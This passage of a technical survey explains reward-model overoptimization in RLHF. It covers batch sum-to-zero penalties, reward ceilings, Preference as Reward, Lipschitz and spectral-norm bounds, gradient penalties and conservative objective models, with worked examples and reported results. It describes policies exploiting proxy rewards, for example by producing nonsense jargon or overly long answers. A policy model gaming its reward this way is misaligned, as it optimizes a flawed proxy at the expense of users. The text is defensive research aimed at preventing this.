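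A third option is a hinge loss, which is zero once the lead exceeds a fixed margin. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* uses one with a margin of 1. All these targets apply to responses in the training set. In the straight-line example, a lead of 2.2 between x = 0 and x = 1 would still give a lead of 22 between x = 0 and x = 10.

### Hidden-state norms and the sum-to-zero penalty

Hong and colleagues looked for the part of the network in which this growth takes place. The score is the dot product of the head's weights w and the last hidden state h, and they split it into three factors:

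r(x, y) = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ,

where ψ is the angle between the two vectors. They started the head at a length of about one, and it was still close to one after training, in each model family and size and averaged over four random seeds. Their explanation uses the gradient of the loss with respect to w, which has length σ(−Δ)‖h⁺ − h⁻‖. At the start of training, the hidden states of the two responses are nearly the same, and later σ(−Δ) is small, so the head never receives a large push. The growth therefore takes place in the hidden states. The average distance between h⁺ and h⁻ rose over training and its spread widened, with a long tail of large values. Hong and colleagues propose that this dispersion of hidden-state norms is the main cause of overoptimization.

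They don't specify whether they measured the norms before or after the final normalization. This matters because RMSNorm without gains would give every hidden state the same length, √d. Their formula holds exactly only if h is the head's input, which in the usual open implementations of Llama and Qwen is the vector after RMSNorm and its gains. In that case, the norms can differ only because some responses point towards coordinates with large gains, and no norm can exceed g_max√d. If they measured the norms before normalization, a larger norm wouldn't by itself raise the score. The distance between h⁺ and h⁻ can also grow without any change in length if the angle between them widens.

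To reduce the dispersion, Hong and colleagues add a penalty on the average score in each training batch. For a batch of B pairs it is

λ · ( (1/2B) Σ r )²,

with the sum running over all 2B scores. They call it batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization and describe it as a penalty on extreme scores. As defined, it mainly fixes the zero point that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves open. A batch with scores of 6, 4, −4 and −6 has an average of zero and incurs no penalty, and the same is true if all four scores double. Adding 1 to each score does incur a penalty, and its gradient pushes all of them down equally.

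There is a weak indirect effect on size. If s is the sum of the two scores in a pair and μ is the overall average score, the expected value of the squared batch average is

μ² + Var(s) / 4B.

The second term penalises scoring both responses to a prompt high or both low, but it doesn't affect the difference between their scores. With B = 128 and λ = 10⁻³, as in most of the experiments, its coefficient is only about 2 × 10⁻⁶. The gradient Hong and colleagues give is proportional to each response's own score, which makes it the gradient of a different penalty, the average of the squared scores. That penalty would also limit the difference. Whether the method limits the size of the scores or mostly centres them depends on which penalty their code computes.

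The experiments used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the gold reward. The training pairs came from 17 language models. Hong and colleagues tested each reward model on other responses to the training prompts from the same 17 models, on responses to new prompts, on responses from four new models, and on responses from the new models to new prompts. They measured accuracy in the first test and Kendall's τ in the other three. A τ of 1 means the same ranking as the gold reward, and 0 means no relation. The table shows the results without and with the penalty.

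| Reward model | Same prompts and models (accuracy) | New prompts (τ) | New models (τ) | Both new (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.813 → 0.813 | 0.616 → 0.620 | 0.512 → 0.525 | 0.507 → 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.842 → 0.842 | 0.684 → 0.685 | 0.560 → 0.562 | 0.557 → 0.557 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.848 → 0.849 | 0.679 → 0.702 | 0.620 → 0.640 | 0.609 → 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.850 → 0.854 | 0.705 → 0.720 | 0.592 → 0.599 | 0.587 → 0.611 |

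The penalty helped more on unfamiliar responses than on familiar ones, and more in the larger models, but the gains were small compared with the drop in τ on unfamiliar responses. Without the penalty, the 3B Qwen model's τ was 0.118 lower on new prompts and new models than on new prompts alone, and the penalty recovered 0.024 of that.

Results from three other losses give some support to the idea that growing leads do harm. A loss that pushed preferred scores up and rejected scores down more strongly did worse than the plain loss in every test in the table. A hinge loss helped slightly in some tests and hurt in others. Dividing each lead by the size of the pair's scores, which makes the loss independent of scale, gave the worst results in every test. Hong and colleagues infer that the norm carries useful information and that a soft penalty is better than removing it.

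These tests measure how well a reward model ranks responses that were not selected for high scores. Hong and colleagues call it overoptimization when training accuracy rises without a matching gain on new data. They also trained a 1.5B Qwen policy against the two 3B Qwen reward models with RLOO, an algorithm that compares responses to the same prompt. With the plain reward model, the gold reward stalled in the second half of training while the proxy reward kept rising, but with the penalized one, the gold reward rose throughout. Both runs used β = 0.05. If the penalized model's scores were less spread out, the same β restrained its policy more, which may explain part of the improvement.

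Experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reward model show more clearly that the penalty changed how responses were ranked. RM-Bench tests reward models on pairs of responses where style favours the better response (easy), the worse one (hard) or neither. When Hong and colleagues raised λ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻², accuracy rose from 47.9% to 55.7% on hard pairs and fell from 87.4% to 81.9% on easy pairs. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. Rescaling the scores can't change accuracy, so the penalized models must have relied less on style.

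Responses averaged 2,180 characters after training on an existing reward model without the penalty, and 1,337 after training on one with λ = 10⁻³. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that corrects for length, was no lower with the penalty (9.0%) than without it (8.4%). If long, polished answers are where the plain reward has its extrapolated maxima, the penalty reduced the incentive to produce them.

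Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found less use for centring. In *BaseReward*, a study of how best to train reward models for images and text, they tried a related penalty on the square of the sum of the preferred and rejected scores. They tested coefficients from 0 to 0.1 and left the penalty out of their default recipe.

### Ceilings and centred rewards

Developers can also limit scores after training the reward model, by transforming them before they reach the policy. The simplest transformation is a ceiling, which replaces r with min(r, m). All responses that scored above m, including the old maximizer, then tie for the highest score, but the optimizer gains nothing by moving from a response at the ceiling to a more extreme one. With a ceiling of 1.75 in the one-dimensional example, an optimizer that starts at x = 0 and moves right could stop at x = 1, the true maximum. A ceiling of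 5 would let it continue to x = 2.6, where the true reward is about −1.6.

Fu and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 policy with PPO, varying both the reward ceiling and the KL coefficient. Another language model compared the policy's responses with the starting model's to measure the win rate. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate, and lowering the ceiling had a similar effect. This fits the example of the 3,000-word response, where lowering the scores had the same effect as raising β.

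A ceiling makes every response above it equally good. The method that Fu and colleagues recommend, Preference as Reward, flattens the reward gradually instead. It compares the response with a reference response y₀ to the same prompt, drawn from the reference policy, and uses

σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y₀) ).

This is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer y to y₀. It lies between 0 and 1. Since the sigmoid is strictly increasing, the transformation doesn't move the maximum for a given y₀, so its effect depends on how hard that maximum is to reach.

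Suppose response A scores 3 points above the reference response and response B scores 30 points above it. Suppose also that a policy that always gives A is 2 nats from the reference policy, and one that always gives B is 13.8 nats away. At β = 0.005, the KL coefficient that Fu and colleagues used in their comparison of methods, the penalties are 0.01 for A and 0.069 for B. With the raw scores, B is ahead by almost 27 points after the penalties. The transformation changes A's score to 0.953 and B's to almost exactly 1, so A is ahead after the penalties, 0.943 to 0.931. Without the KL penalty, B would still be ahead after the transformation.

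A bounded reward also limits how far the best policy can be from the reference policy. The best policy scores at least as high as the reference on the penalized objective, so its KL divergence can't exceed its gain in expected reward divided by β. Under Preference as Reward, the reference policy averages a reward of 0.5, and no policy can average more than 1. At β = 0.005, the KL limit is therefore 100 nats, which is too loose to keep the policy near the data on its own.

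Subtracting the reference response's score does not change the best policy if the reward is otherwise unchanged, because it shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount. It does matter when the result is passed through a sigmoid. The Bradley-Terry loss does not fix the zero point of each prompt's scores, so without centring some prompts may start on the flat part of the sigmoid, where better responses get almost no extra reward. In the experiments, a sigmoid without centring did much worse than one centred on a single reference response.

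Fu and colleagues compared several transformations after one pass through the training prompts. The length-corrected win rates below are against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Standardized by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
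| Logarithm of a sigmoid, centred on a high percentile of reference scores | 47.6% |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8% |

Training on the raw score led to a collapse, with responses such as a nonsensical string of impressive aerospace terms. Clipping bounds each score but still failed, probably because its upper limit follows the running mean and rises with the policy's scores. Standardizing failed and rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 worked, although both preserve the order of scores at any given moment. This is probably because the range of a large set of scores is several times their standard deviation, so dividing by the range shrinks the rewards more and gives the KL penalty more weight. In a second pass, the policy trained on range-scaled rewards declined, while the one trained with Preference as Reward held its win rate.

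Adding an L2 penalty to reward model training did not help in the same comparison, and the policy's win rate was 0.0%. Fu and colleagues don't specify whether the penalty applied to the weights or the scores, so the result can't count as a test of weight decay.

They also compared the reward model's preference probabilities with the judge's verdicts. The two agreed fairly well up to a probability of about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference response's. Beyond that, higher scores were a less reliable guide to quality. In this setting, scores became unreliable well before they became extreme, so a ceiling would have to be low to exclude the unreliable range.

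The advantage of bounded rewards was smaller under GRPO. When an eight-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on raw scores, its win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 while the proxy reward rose. With Preference as Reward, the proxy reward also rose as the win rate fell, but the win rate ended near 0.62. Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to the absence of a critic, the network that predicts future rewards in PPO and that large rewards can destabilize. GRPO's division of rewards by their standard deviation within each group may also contribute. Two responses that score 5 and 7 points above the reference have transformed rewards of 0.993 and 0.999, a negligible difference under PPO. If they are the only two in their group, GRPO turns these rewards into −1 and +1 and pushes the policy towards the higher-scoring response as strongly as it would without the sigmoid.

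## Lipschitz, spectral-norm and gradient penalties on the reward model

A ceiling on the reward applies equally to all high-scoring responses, however far they are from the data. A limit on the reward's slope is more selective, because the most a response can score above those in the data is proportional to its distance from them. Developers express this limit as a bound on the reward model's Lipschitz constant.

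### What a limit on slope allows

Let r be a reward and d a measure of distance between inputs. The reward has a Lipschitz bound L if

|r(y) − r(y′)| ≤ L · d(y, y′) for all inputs y and y′,

and its Lipschitz constant is the smallest L that satisfies this. For a differentiable function on a convex domain, with ordinary straight-line distance, the constant equals the greatest length of the gradient, according to Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. A linear reward a·x + c therefore has the constant ‖a‖. The function ‖x‖² has no constant on an unlimited domain, because it keeps getting steeper. Qi, Wang and Zhang (2023) give both examples in *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant*.

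A quadratic has a Lipschitz constant on a bounded range. The true reward in the one-dimensional example, 2x − x², has slope 2 − 2x. Between x = −10 and x = 10, it is steepest at x = −10, where the slope is 22, so its constant on that range is 22. The fitted line, 2x − 0.25, has a constant of 2.

Now let y be any response and yᵢ the response in the data that is closest to it. Setting y′ = yᵢ gives

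r(y) ≤ r(yᵢ) + L · d(y, yᵢ),

so a score can exceed that of the nearest data point by at most L times the distance. Suppose the data in the example extend to x = 1, where the line scores 1.75. At x = 10 the bound is 1.75 + 2 × 9 = 19.75, which is exactly the line's score there. With half the slope, the score could rise by only 9 points beyond the data instead of 18.

The data also set a minimum for L. A 90% preference corresponds to a score difference of 2.2 points, so if the two responses are 0.5 apart, L must be at least 4.4. The same L applies everywhere, so the steepest difference in the data determines how fast scores may rise outside the data. With L = 4.4, a response at a distance of 9 from its nearest neighbor in the data could score almost 40 points above that neighbor.

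### Spectral normalization and the product bound

Computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is hard (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025, *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*), so researchers calculate an upper bound from the weights. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W has a Lipschitz constant equal to the spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. Every matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions by factors called singular values, and the spectral norm is the largest of these.

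Power iteration estimates the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value, without computing the other singular values. The method starts with a random vector v of length 1, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Before rescaling, each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction of W by the square of that direction's singular value, so the direction that W stretches most soon dominates. The length of Wv is then close to the spectral norm. For example, if W triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, its spectral norm is 3. When v starts with equal coordinates, the initial estimate is 2.24, and it rises to 2.98 after one round and 2.9998 after two.

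Spectral normalization divides W by this estimate, which gives the layer a Lipschitz constant of 1. Miyato and colleagues introduced it in 2018 for generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. A milder version rescales W only when its norm exceeds a chosen limit. Because the weights change little between training steps, one round of power iteration per step is usually enough.

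To get from layers to a whole network, suppose f changes by at most L₁ per unit of its input and g by at most L₂ per unit of its own. A unit change in x then changes f(x) by at most L₁, and g(f(x)) by at most L₁L₂. A ReLU has a constant of 1, so a ReLU network with weight matrices W₁ to W_k satisfies

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_k‖.

This bound is usually loose. It is exact only if some input direction is stretched the most in every layer and passes through units that are switched on. The small network from earlier, r(x) = max(0, x) − 0.5 max(0, x − 2), has weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −0.5), with lengths 1.41 and 1.12. The bound is therefore 1.58, but the steepest slope is 1. In deep networks the gaps multiply, and ten layers with a norm of 2 each give a bound of 1,024.

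Liu, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Smooth Neural Functions via Lipschitz Regularization*, penalize the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds. They found that an earlier penalty on each layer's spectral norm had different effects in networks with 5 and 10 layers, so its strength needed retuning whenever the depth changed.

The bound is loose, but it can distinguish between networks. Newhouse and colleagues compared two image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate. The one trained with a limit on its singular values had a bound of 15.2, while the one trained with ordinary weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8. The first classifier's accuracy fell more slowly as an attacker altered the images.

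### How weight decay affects the spectral norm

Weight decay penalizes the squared Frobenius norm of W, which is the sum of its squared entries and also of its squared singular values. The spectral norm can't exceed the Frobenius norm. Each decay step shrinks all singular values by the same factor, so it also lowers the product bound. Qi and colleagues list weight decay among the methods that reduce a network's Lipschitz constant.

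However, weight decay only weakly discourages a single large singular value. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (Abuduweili and Liu, 2024) gives the spectral norm of a large random matrix with N rows, n columns and entries of variance 1 as about √N + √n. For 4,096 rows and columns this is 128, while the Frobenius norm is about 4,096. Adding a component that stretches one direction by a factor of 256 roughly doubles the spectral norm, but it raises the squared Frobenius norm, which weight decay penalizes, by only 0.4%. A reward model could therefore become much more sensitive to one feature with almost no increase in the weight decay penalty.

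Whether weight decay guarantees a limit on a matrix's spectral norm also depends on the optimizer. The Muon optimizer limits the spectral norm of each update to the learning rate η. With decay coefficient λ, a matrix of norm s has a norm of at most (1 − ηλ)s + η after one step, so its norm can't grow past 1/λ. A coefficient of 0.1 thus limits every matrix to a norm of 10. AdamW gives no such guarantee, because the spectral norm of its updates has no fixed limit. Even with Muon, the product bound for 30 matrices of norm 10 would be 10^30.

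### Gradient penalties and where they act

A gradient penalty measures slope directly. Developers choose some inputs xⱼ and add

α Σⱼ ‖∇r(xⱼ)‖²

to the training loss, where ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to the input and α is the strength of the penalty. This avoids the loose product bound, but the penalty acts only at the chosen inputs.

Liu and colleagues showed that a gradient penalty can fail to smooth a network away from the points where it is applied. They trained a network to turn the outline of a cat into a circle as a number t goes from 0 to 1, and penalized the gradient at t = 1/3 and t = 2/3. The trained network was flat at those two values, but the whole change of shape happened before t = 1/3.

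A reward model that gets the gradient penalty only at its training responses can have a gentle slope at each response and still rise steeply beyond them. Developers could instead apply the penalty at points sampled from the policy's latest outputs, where the optimizer is searching, but they would then have to keep updating the reward model during policy training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate method that acts on the policy's gradient.

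Adversarial training is a close relative of the gradient penalty. *RRPO* (2025) applies it to a reward model for emotional speech, because a policy can learn subtle distortions that raise the reward and make the speech sound worse. If h is the embedding of a recording (the vector that represents it inside the network) and ℓ is the training loss, the method moves h by a distance ε in the direction that increases the loss fastest:

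δ = ε ∇ℓ(h) / ‖∇ℓ(h)‖.

The reward model then trains on h + δ as well. For small ε, the loss at the new point is about ℓ(h) + ε‖∇ℓ(h)‖, so minimizing it also penalizes the gradient norm. Training this way covers only a neighborhood of radius ε around each training example, so it may stop small distortions but leaves distant inputs unconstrained.

### A small slope can still lead to the edge

Limiting the Lipschitz constant L caps the height of an extrapolated maximum, but doesn't necessarily move the maximum closer to the data. Dividing a reward by its L gives it a constant of 1 without moving the maximum, as in the earlier example of lines fitted with weight decay.

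For a linear reward with several inputs, L is the length of the weight vector. Minimizing squared error with a cap on this length is equivalent to ridge regression, so the cap, like weight decay, can move the maximum towards the data or away from it.

A cap on slope can even raise the maximum. Suppose the reward model can represent any function of the form ax − bx² plus a constant, and the true reward has this form. If a and b are positive, the model's slope on the range from −10 to 10 is steepest at x = −10, where it is a + 20b. We minimize the squared error on the data while keeping a + 20b within the cap. The table shows the results.

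| Cap on L | Fitted reward, without its constant | Highest fitted score | Where it lies | True reward there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2x − x² | 1.00 | x = 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 1.99x − 0.50x² | 1.85 | x = 1.985 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 1.98x − 0.20x² | 4.68 | x = 4.93 | −14.4 |
| 2 | 1.98x − 0.001x² | 19.38 | x = 10 | −80 |
| 0.2 | 0.2x | 1.75 | x = 10 | −80 |

The true reward is steepest far from the data. Dropping the x² term is the way to meet the cap on the slope that least harms the fit to the data, but it is the only term that makes the reward fall. As the cap falls from 22 to 2, the maximum moves from x = 1 to the edge of the range and its height rises from 1 to 19.38. Only a cap well below 2 lowers the height again.

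A more flexible network could do better under a cap of 2 by rising to x = 1 and then falling gently. But without data beyond the peak, the loss does not favor that solution over a line that keeps rising.

### The lower envelope

One function with a limited slope always has its maximum in the data. Suppose we know the values v₁, …, v_n of the responses y₁, …, y_n. The lower envelope is

r_low(y) = maxᵢ ( vᵢ − L · d(y, yᵢ) ).

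Each data point is the tip of a cone that descends with slope L in every direction, and the envelope at any point is the height of the highest cone there.

The envelope r_low reaches its maximum only at the data point with the largest value, or at several if they tie. Let v* be that value and y* a data point that has it. Distances are never negative, so no term in the formula exceeds its vᵢ, and r_low(y) ≤ v* everywhere. At y*, the term for y* has distance zero, so the envelope reaches v*. At any y that isn't a data point with value v*, every term is below v*, because either vᵢ is smaller than v* or the distance is positive.

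If the values vᵢ are the true rewards and L is at least the Lipschitz constant of the true reward R, then R(y) ≥ vᵢ − L · d(y, yᵢ) for every i. Therefore R(y) ≥ r_low(y), so the envelope never overestimates the true reward. An optimizer can't exploit such a reward, but it also can't use it to find a response better than the best one in the data.

Suppose the data in the one-dimensional example are x = 0 and x = 0.5, with true rewards of 0 and 0.75. The guarantee needs L = 22. At x = 1, the best possible response, the envelope is 0.75 − 22 × 0.5 = −10.25, so the optimizer stays at 0.5. With L = 2 the envelope at x = 1 rises to −0.25, but the optimizer stays at 0.5 because the proof holds for any positive L. Setting L too small affects only the guarantee. For example, at x = −10 the envelope with L = 2 is −20, while the true reward is −120.

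Applying this to language would be difficult. Nobody knows the Lipschitz constant of human judgment, and comparisons don't supply the values vᵢ, so a reward model would have to. If that model overrates one of the responses in the data, the envelope may peak there. New prompts are also a problem. If the distance between two prompt-response pairs is the distance between their prompts plus the distance between their responses, the envelope for a new prompt peaks at a response copied from the data, the one with the best combination of a high value and a prompt similar to the new one.

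There is also an upper envelope, minᵢ ( vᵢ + L · d(y, yᵢ) ). Every function that matches the data with a Lipschitz constant of at most L lies between the lower and upper envelopes. With the two data points above and L = 22, a reward model's score at x = 10 could be anywhere from −208 to 210. A Lipschitz limit doesn't determine where in this range the score falls, so finding a maximum near the data requires a further preference for low scores far from the data. Some researchers in design optimization combine smooth surrogate models with such a preference.

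### Experiments in control and imitation

Most experiments with Lipschitz limits in reinforcement learning concern value functions, which are networks that predict how much reward an agent will collect. *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) studied agents that train in a learned simulation of their environment. If the value function is steep, a small error in a simulated state becomes a large error in the predicted reward.

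The experiments compared spectral normalization with a local penalty on five simulated robot tasks. For each state, the local penalty looks for the perturbation of up to 0.1 that most changes the predicted value, and penalizes that change. On the three harder tasks (Humanoid, Ant and Walker), spectral normalization gave little improvement over the same agent without it. The local penalty did better, and on Humanoid it matched the final performance of an agent with an ensemble of simulations in about 60% as many environment steps.

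The difference arose because a global limit tight enough to help where it was needed made the function too rigid to fit well elsewhere. On Walker, limiting each layer's norm to 10 reduced the harm from simulation errors to about the level of the local method, but the agent performed much worse. On a simpler pendulum task, the researchers varied the bound on the whole network. As the bound rose from 100 to 1,000, the value function's fitting error fell sharply, then levelled off at higher bounds, while the harm from simulation errors kept increasing. Agents did best with bounds between 1,000 and 4,000.

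Another difficulty is that spectral normalization changes training as well as the function. Mehta, Mahajan and Kumar (2022), in *Effects of Spectral Normalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that in a ReLU network without bias terms, dividing layers by their norms also divides the gradients by the product of those norms, which resembles an automatic adjustment of the learning rate. When they normalized value functions in games with several cooperating agents, final performance hardly changed in warehouse tasks but improved considerably in two StarCraft II battle scenarios. Some of this improvement may come from steadier training rather than a smoother function.

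*Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) studies a setting closer to reward modeling, in which a network learns to tell an expert's behavior from the agent's and its output serves as the agent's reward. In the paper's experiments, the method performed well only if this learned reward was locally Lipschitz. But the network keeps training on the agent's newest behavior, while a reward model in RLHF is usually fixed as the policy moves away from the data the reward model was trained on.

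Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, apply a smoothness penalty to rewards from a vision-language model. The reward is the similarity between the model's embedding of a camera image and its embedding of a written goal. For each pair of states in a short window of time, the penalty is

( |difference in reward| / distance between states − 1 )²,

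after dividing rewards and states by their averages in the window. This draws the ratio towards 1 from both sides, so it penalizes flat rewards as well as steep ones and doesn't impose an upper bound on L.

Koussios and colleagues used the penalty only in two classic control tasks, where the distance between states reflects progress. They used a different penalty in two tasks with robot arms and hands, where it doesn't. In MountainCar, where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, they used only the smoothness penalty. It reduced the gap between the learned and true rewards from 0.311 to 0.233 on a measure that ignores differences in scale. The agents also learned faster. The reward model kept training on the states that the agent visited, so this result doesn't show how a fixed reward model would behave far from its data.

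### Transformers with certified bounds

Standard transformers have no useful global Lipschitz bound. Dot-product attention, the operation through which tokens exchange information, has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unbounded. RMSNorm is also very sensitive to small inputs. If the constant added under its square root is 10⁻⁶, its slope at h = 0 is 1,000, and without that constant the slope has no limit. RMSNorm therefore puts a ceiling on the score but can also make it change very quickly.

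Newhouse and colleagues built transformers with a bounded Lipschitz constant. They removed the normalization layers and divided attention scores by d instead of the usual √d, where d is the dimension of the vectors that attention compares. They also replaced the sum of each block's input and output with a weighted average, and limited the norms of the weight matrices after every training step. They trained models of 145 million parameters on internet text and measured how often each predicted the next token correctly.

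| Certified Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| 10^110 | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| 10^264 | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |
| None (ordinary transformer) | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |

The model with a bound of 10 lost almost half the accuracy of the ordinary one. The model that matched the ordinary one needed four times as many tokens, and its bound was 10^264. A bound of 10^264 points per unit of distance would not restrict a reward model's scores any further, because RMSNorm alone limited them to a range of 128 points in the earlier example.

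The true constant is probably much smaller than the certified one. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with the 10^264 bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. But that batch was ordinary text, and an optimizer searching for high rewards may find inputs closer to the worst case. Results were better on a small Shakespeare dataset, where a model with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy. A bound might reduce accuracy less in a reward model than in a language model, since a reward model outputs a single number, but reward models usually start from language models pretrained without such bounds.

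### Which distance to use for text

A Lipschitz constant has little meaning without a suitable distance. The usual distances assume fixed-length vectors, but text is discrete and varies in length, as Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) explain in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. They instead use the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. They derive a product bound in this distance for convolutional text classifiers, networks that combine neighboring characters layer by layer. If the score of the predicted class leads by m and this lead has Lipschitz constant G, then up to m/G character edits (rounded down) cannot change the prediction.

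The guarantees covered only small edits. On AG-News, a dataset of news stories sorted by topic, the method certified correct predictions for 38.8% of the texts against any single edit and for 13.9% against any two. Preventing an extrapolated maximum would require limiting the effect of changes to hundreds or thousands of characters.

Edit distance has the same problem with an added "not", which takes only four edits including the space. If 90% of labelers prefer the version without it, the reward model must score that version 2.2 points higher, so L must be at least 0.55 per character. A response 3,000 characters away could then score 1,650 points higher without violating the limit.

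With embeddings, the distance between two texts depends on how one combines the differences between their tokens. Newhouse and colleagues measure the difference at each position and take the largest. They also cap the root mean square of every token's embedding at 1, so two texts of equal length are never more than 2 apart. A reward model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 in this distance could give one text at most 20 points more than another of the same length. This limits how high the reward can go, but the limit is the same whether the second text is a small revision of the first or complete nonsense.

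A third choice is the distance between hidden states. With respect to the reward head's input vector, the Lipschitz constant is the length of the head's weight vector, ‖w‖. This length stayed close to one in the experiments by Hong and colleagues, so spectral normalization of the head alone would change very little. The layers below the head can still move the hidden states of two responses further apart, as they did in those experiments. Measuring distance in a frozen copy of the network would keep the measure fixed, but it would still depend on which differences pretraining had captured.

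Researchers have used distances based on meaning to restrain the policy. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with one that is smaller when probability moves between tokens with similar meanings, and reports better results than with KL. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a constraint on the policy from the hidden representation of its reward model. Both methods limit the optimizer, so they don't make the reward itself smoother.

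### Language reward models with related penalties

A brief literature search found no language reward models trained with spectral normalization or an input-gradient penalty. The closest work smooths scores in other ways.

Nikulkov (2026) penalizes jumps in score between neighboring tokens in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*. An ordinary reward model can output a score after every token, but its training uses only the last one, and the earlier scores are mostly noise. Nikulkov adds to the loss the squared differences between each score and the next, and between each score and the final one. In a reward model with 8 billion parameters, the mean squared jump fell from 4.27 to 0.23, while accuracy on complete responses stayed about the same (90.3% and 90.4%). Results were similar for other sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

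These penalties compare parts of the same response, so they don't limit the difference between two responses. They also adjust earlier scores towards later ones, which they treat as fixed, so they put no direct pressure on the final score. The remaining jumps have a mean square of 0.23, which makes a typical step about half a point, and the score could still rise by 480 points over 1,000 tokens if every step were upward.

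*reWordBench* (2025) instead trains reward models to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. In effect, this sets the distance between paraphrases to zero and encourages smoothness in meaning rather than in wording. The resulting models were also more robust to kinds of rewording they weren't trained on, and using them to align a language model gave better outputs. This is the most direct evidence that smoothing a language reward model helps. But because paraphrases stay close in meaning to the original response, training on them does not push scores down for responses unlike any in the data.

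*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) adds language-modeling losses to reward model training to preserve the pretrained network's ability to generate text. This improved accuracy on unfamiliar data and reduced overoptimization. The method constrains what the hidden states represent but doesn't constrain how fast the score changes.

Tests may be lacking partly because, as Lambert observes, many regularizers other than the KL penalty appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next, once developers have simplified the training setup. Lipschitz limits are also hard to apply in practice, because certified bounds for transformers either greatly reduce accuracy or are too large to matter. A local penalty in the hidden states of a frozen model would be easier to test. The test would need to track a gold reward and, as with weight decay,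 adjust β to the scale of the scores.

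## Reward models trained to give unfamiliar inputs low scores

A smoothness limit restricts how fast a score can change, up or down, while pessimistic training pushes scores down where there are no data. The lower envelope gives low scores there by construction, but a neural network has to be trained to do this. Much of the early work comes from design optimization, in which engineers fit a network, called a surrogate, to measurements of past designs and then search for the design it scores highest.

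### Smoothness and pessimism with the same data

Suppose again that the data in the one-dimensional example are x = 0 and x = 0.5, with true rewards of 0 and 0.75, and that the reward model has the form ax − bx². Any model with a = 1.5 + 0.5b fits both points exactly, so the regularizer determines b. The table shows the exact fits that three regularizers would produce on the range from −10 to 10.

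| What the regularizer minimizes | Fitted reward | Highest score | Where it lies | True reward there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared weights, a² + b² | 1.2x + 0.6x² | 72 | x = 10 | −80 |
| Steepest slope | 1.5x | 15 | x = 10 | −80 |
| Highest score | 3x − 3x² | 0.75 | x = 0.5 | 0.75 |

The fit with the smallest weights happens to curve upwards, and the fit with the gentlest slope is a straight line. Both have their maximum at the edge of the range. Minimizing the highest score instead puts the maximum at x = 0.5, the better of the two data points. An exact fit must score 0.75 there, so its maximum can't be lower than 0.75.

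The pessimistic curve is also by far the steepest of the three, with a slope of 63 at x = −10, so a smoothness penalty would work against it. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) make the related point in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* that encouraging smoothness may not help when the true function is not smooth. Like the lower envelope, the pessimistic curve keeps the optimizer from reaching the better response at x = 1.

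### Conservative objective models

Trabucco and colleagues train a surrogate f so that it doesn't overrate the designs that an optimizer would pick. Each training step has two parts:

1. Take designs from the data and change each one by 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate, x ← x + η∇f(x).
2. Update the surrogate to lower its scores for the designs that the ascent found, raise its scores for the designs in the data, and fit the measured values.

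The update reduces a single loss, in which v is a design's measured value and α sets the degree of pessimism:

½ E_data[ (f(x) − v)² ] + α ( E_found[ f(x) ] − E_data[ f(x) ] ).

Without the last term, the surrogate could satisfy the penalty by scoring every input too low, including those in the data. As the surrogate changes, the ascent ends at different inputs, and the next updates lower their scores. False peaks that the ascent can reach from the data therefore tend to disappear.

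If α is too large, the surrogate scores the data above all other designs, and the optimizer can't move away from it. The right value also depends on the scale of the measurements. Trabucco and colleagues therefore adjust α during training so that the designs the optimizer finds score at most τ higher than the data on average. On normalized measurements, they used τ = 0.5 for continuous designs and τ = 2 for discrete ones.

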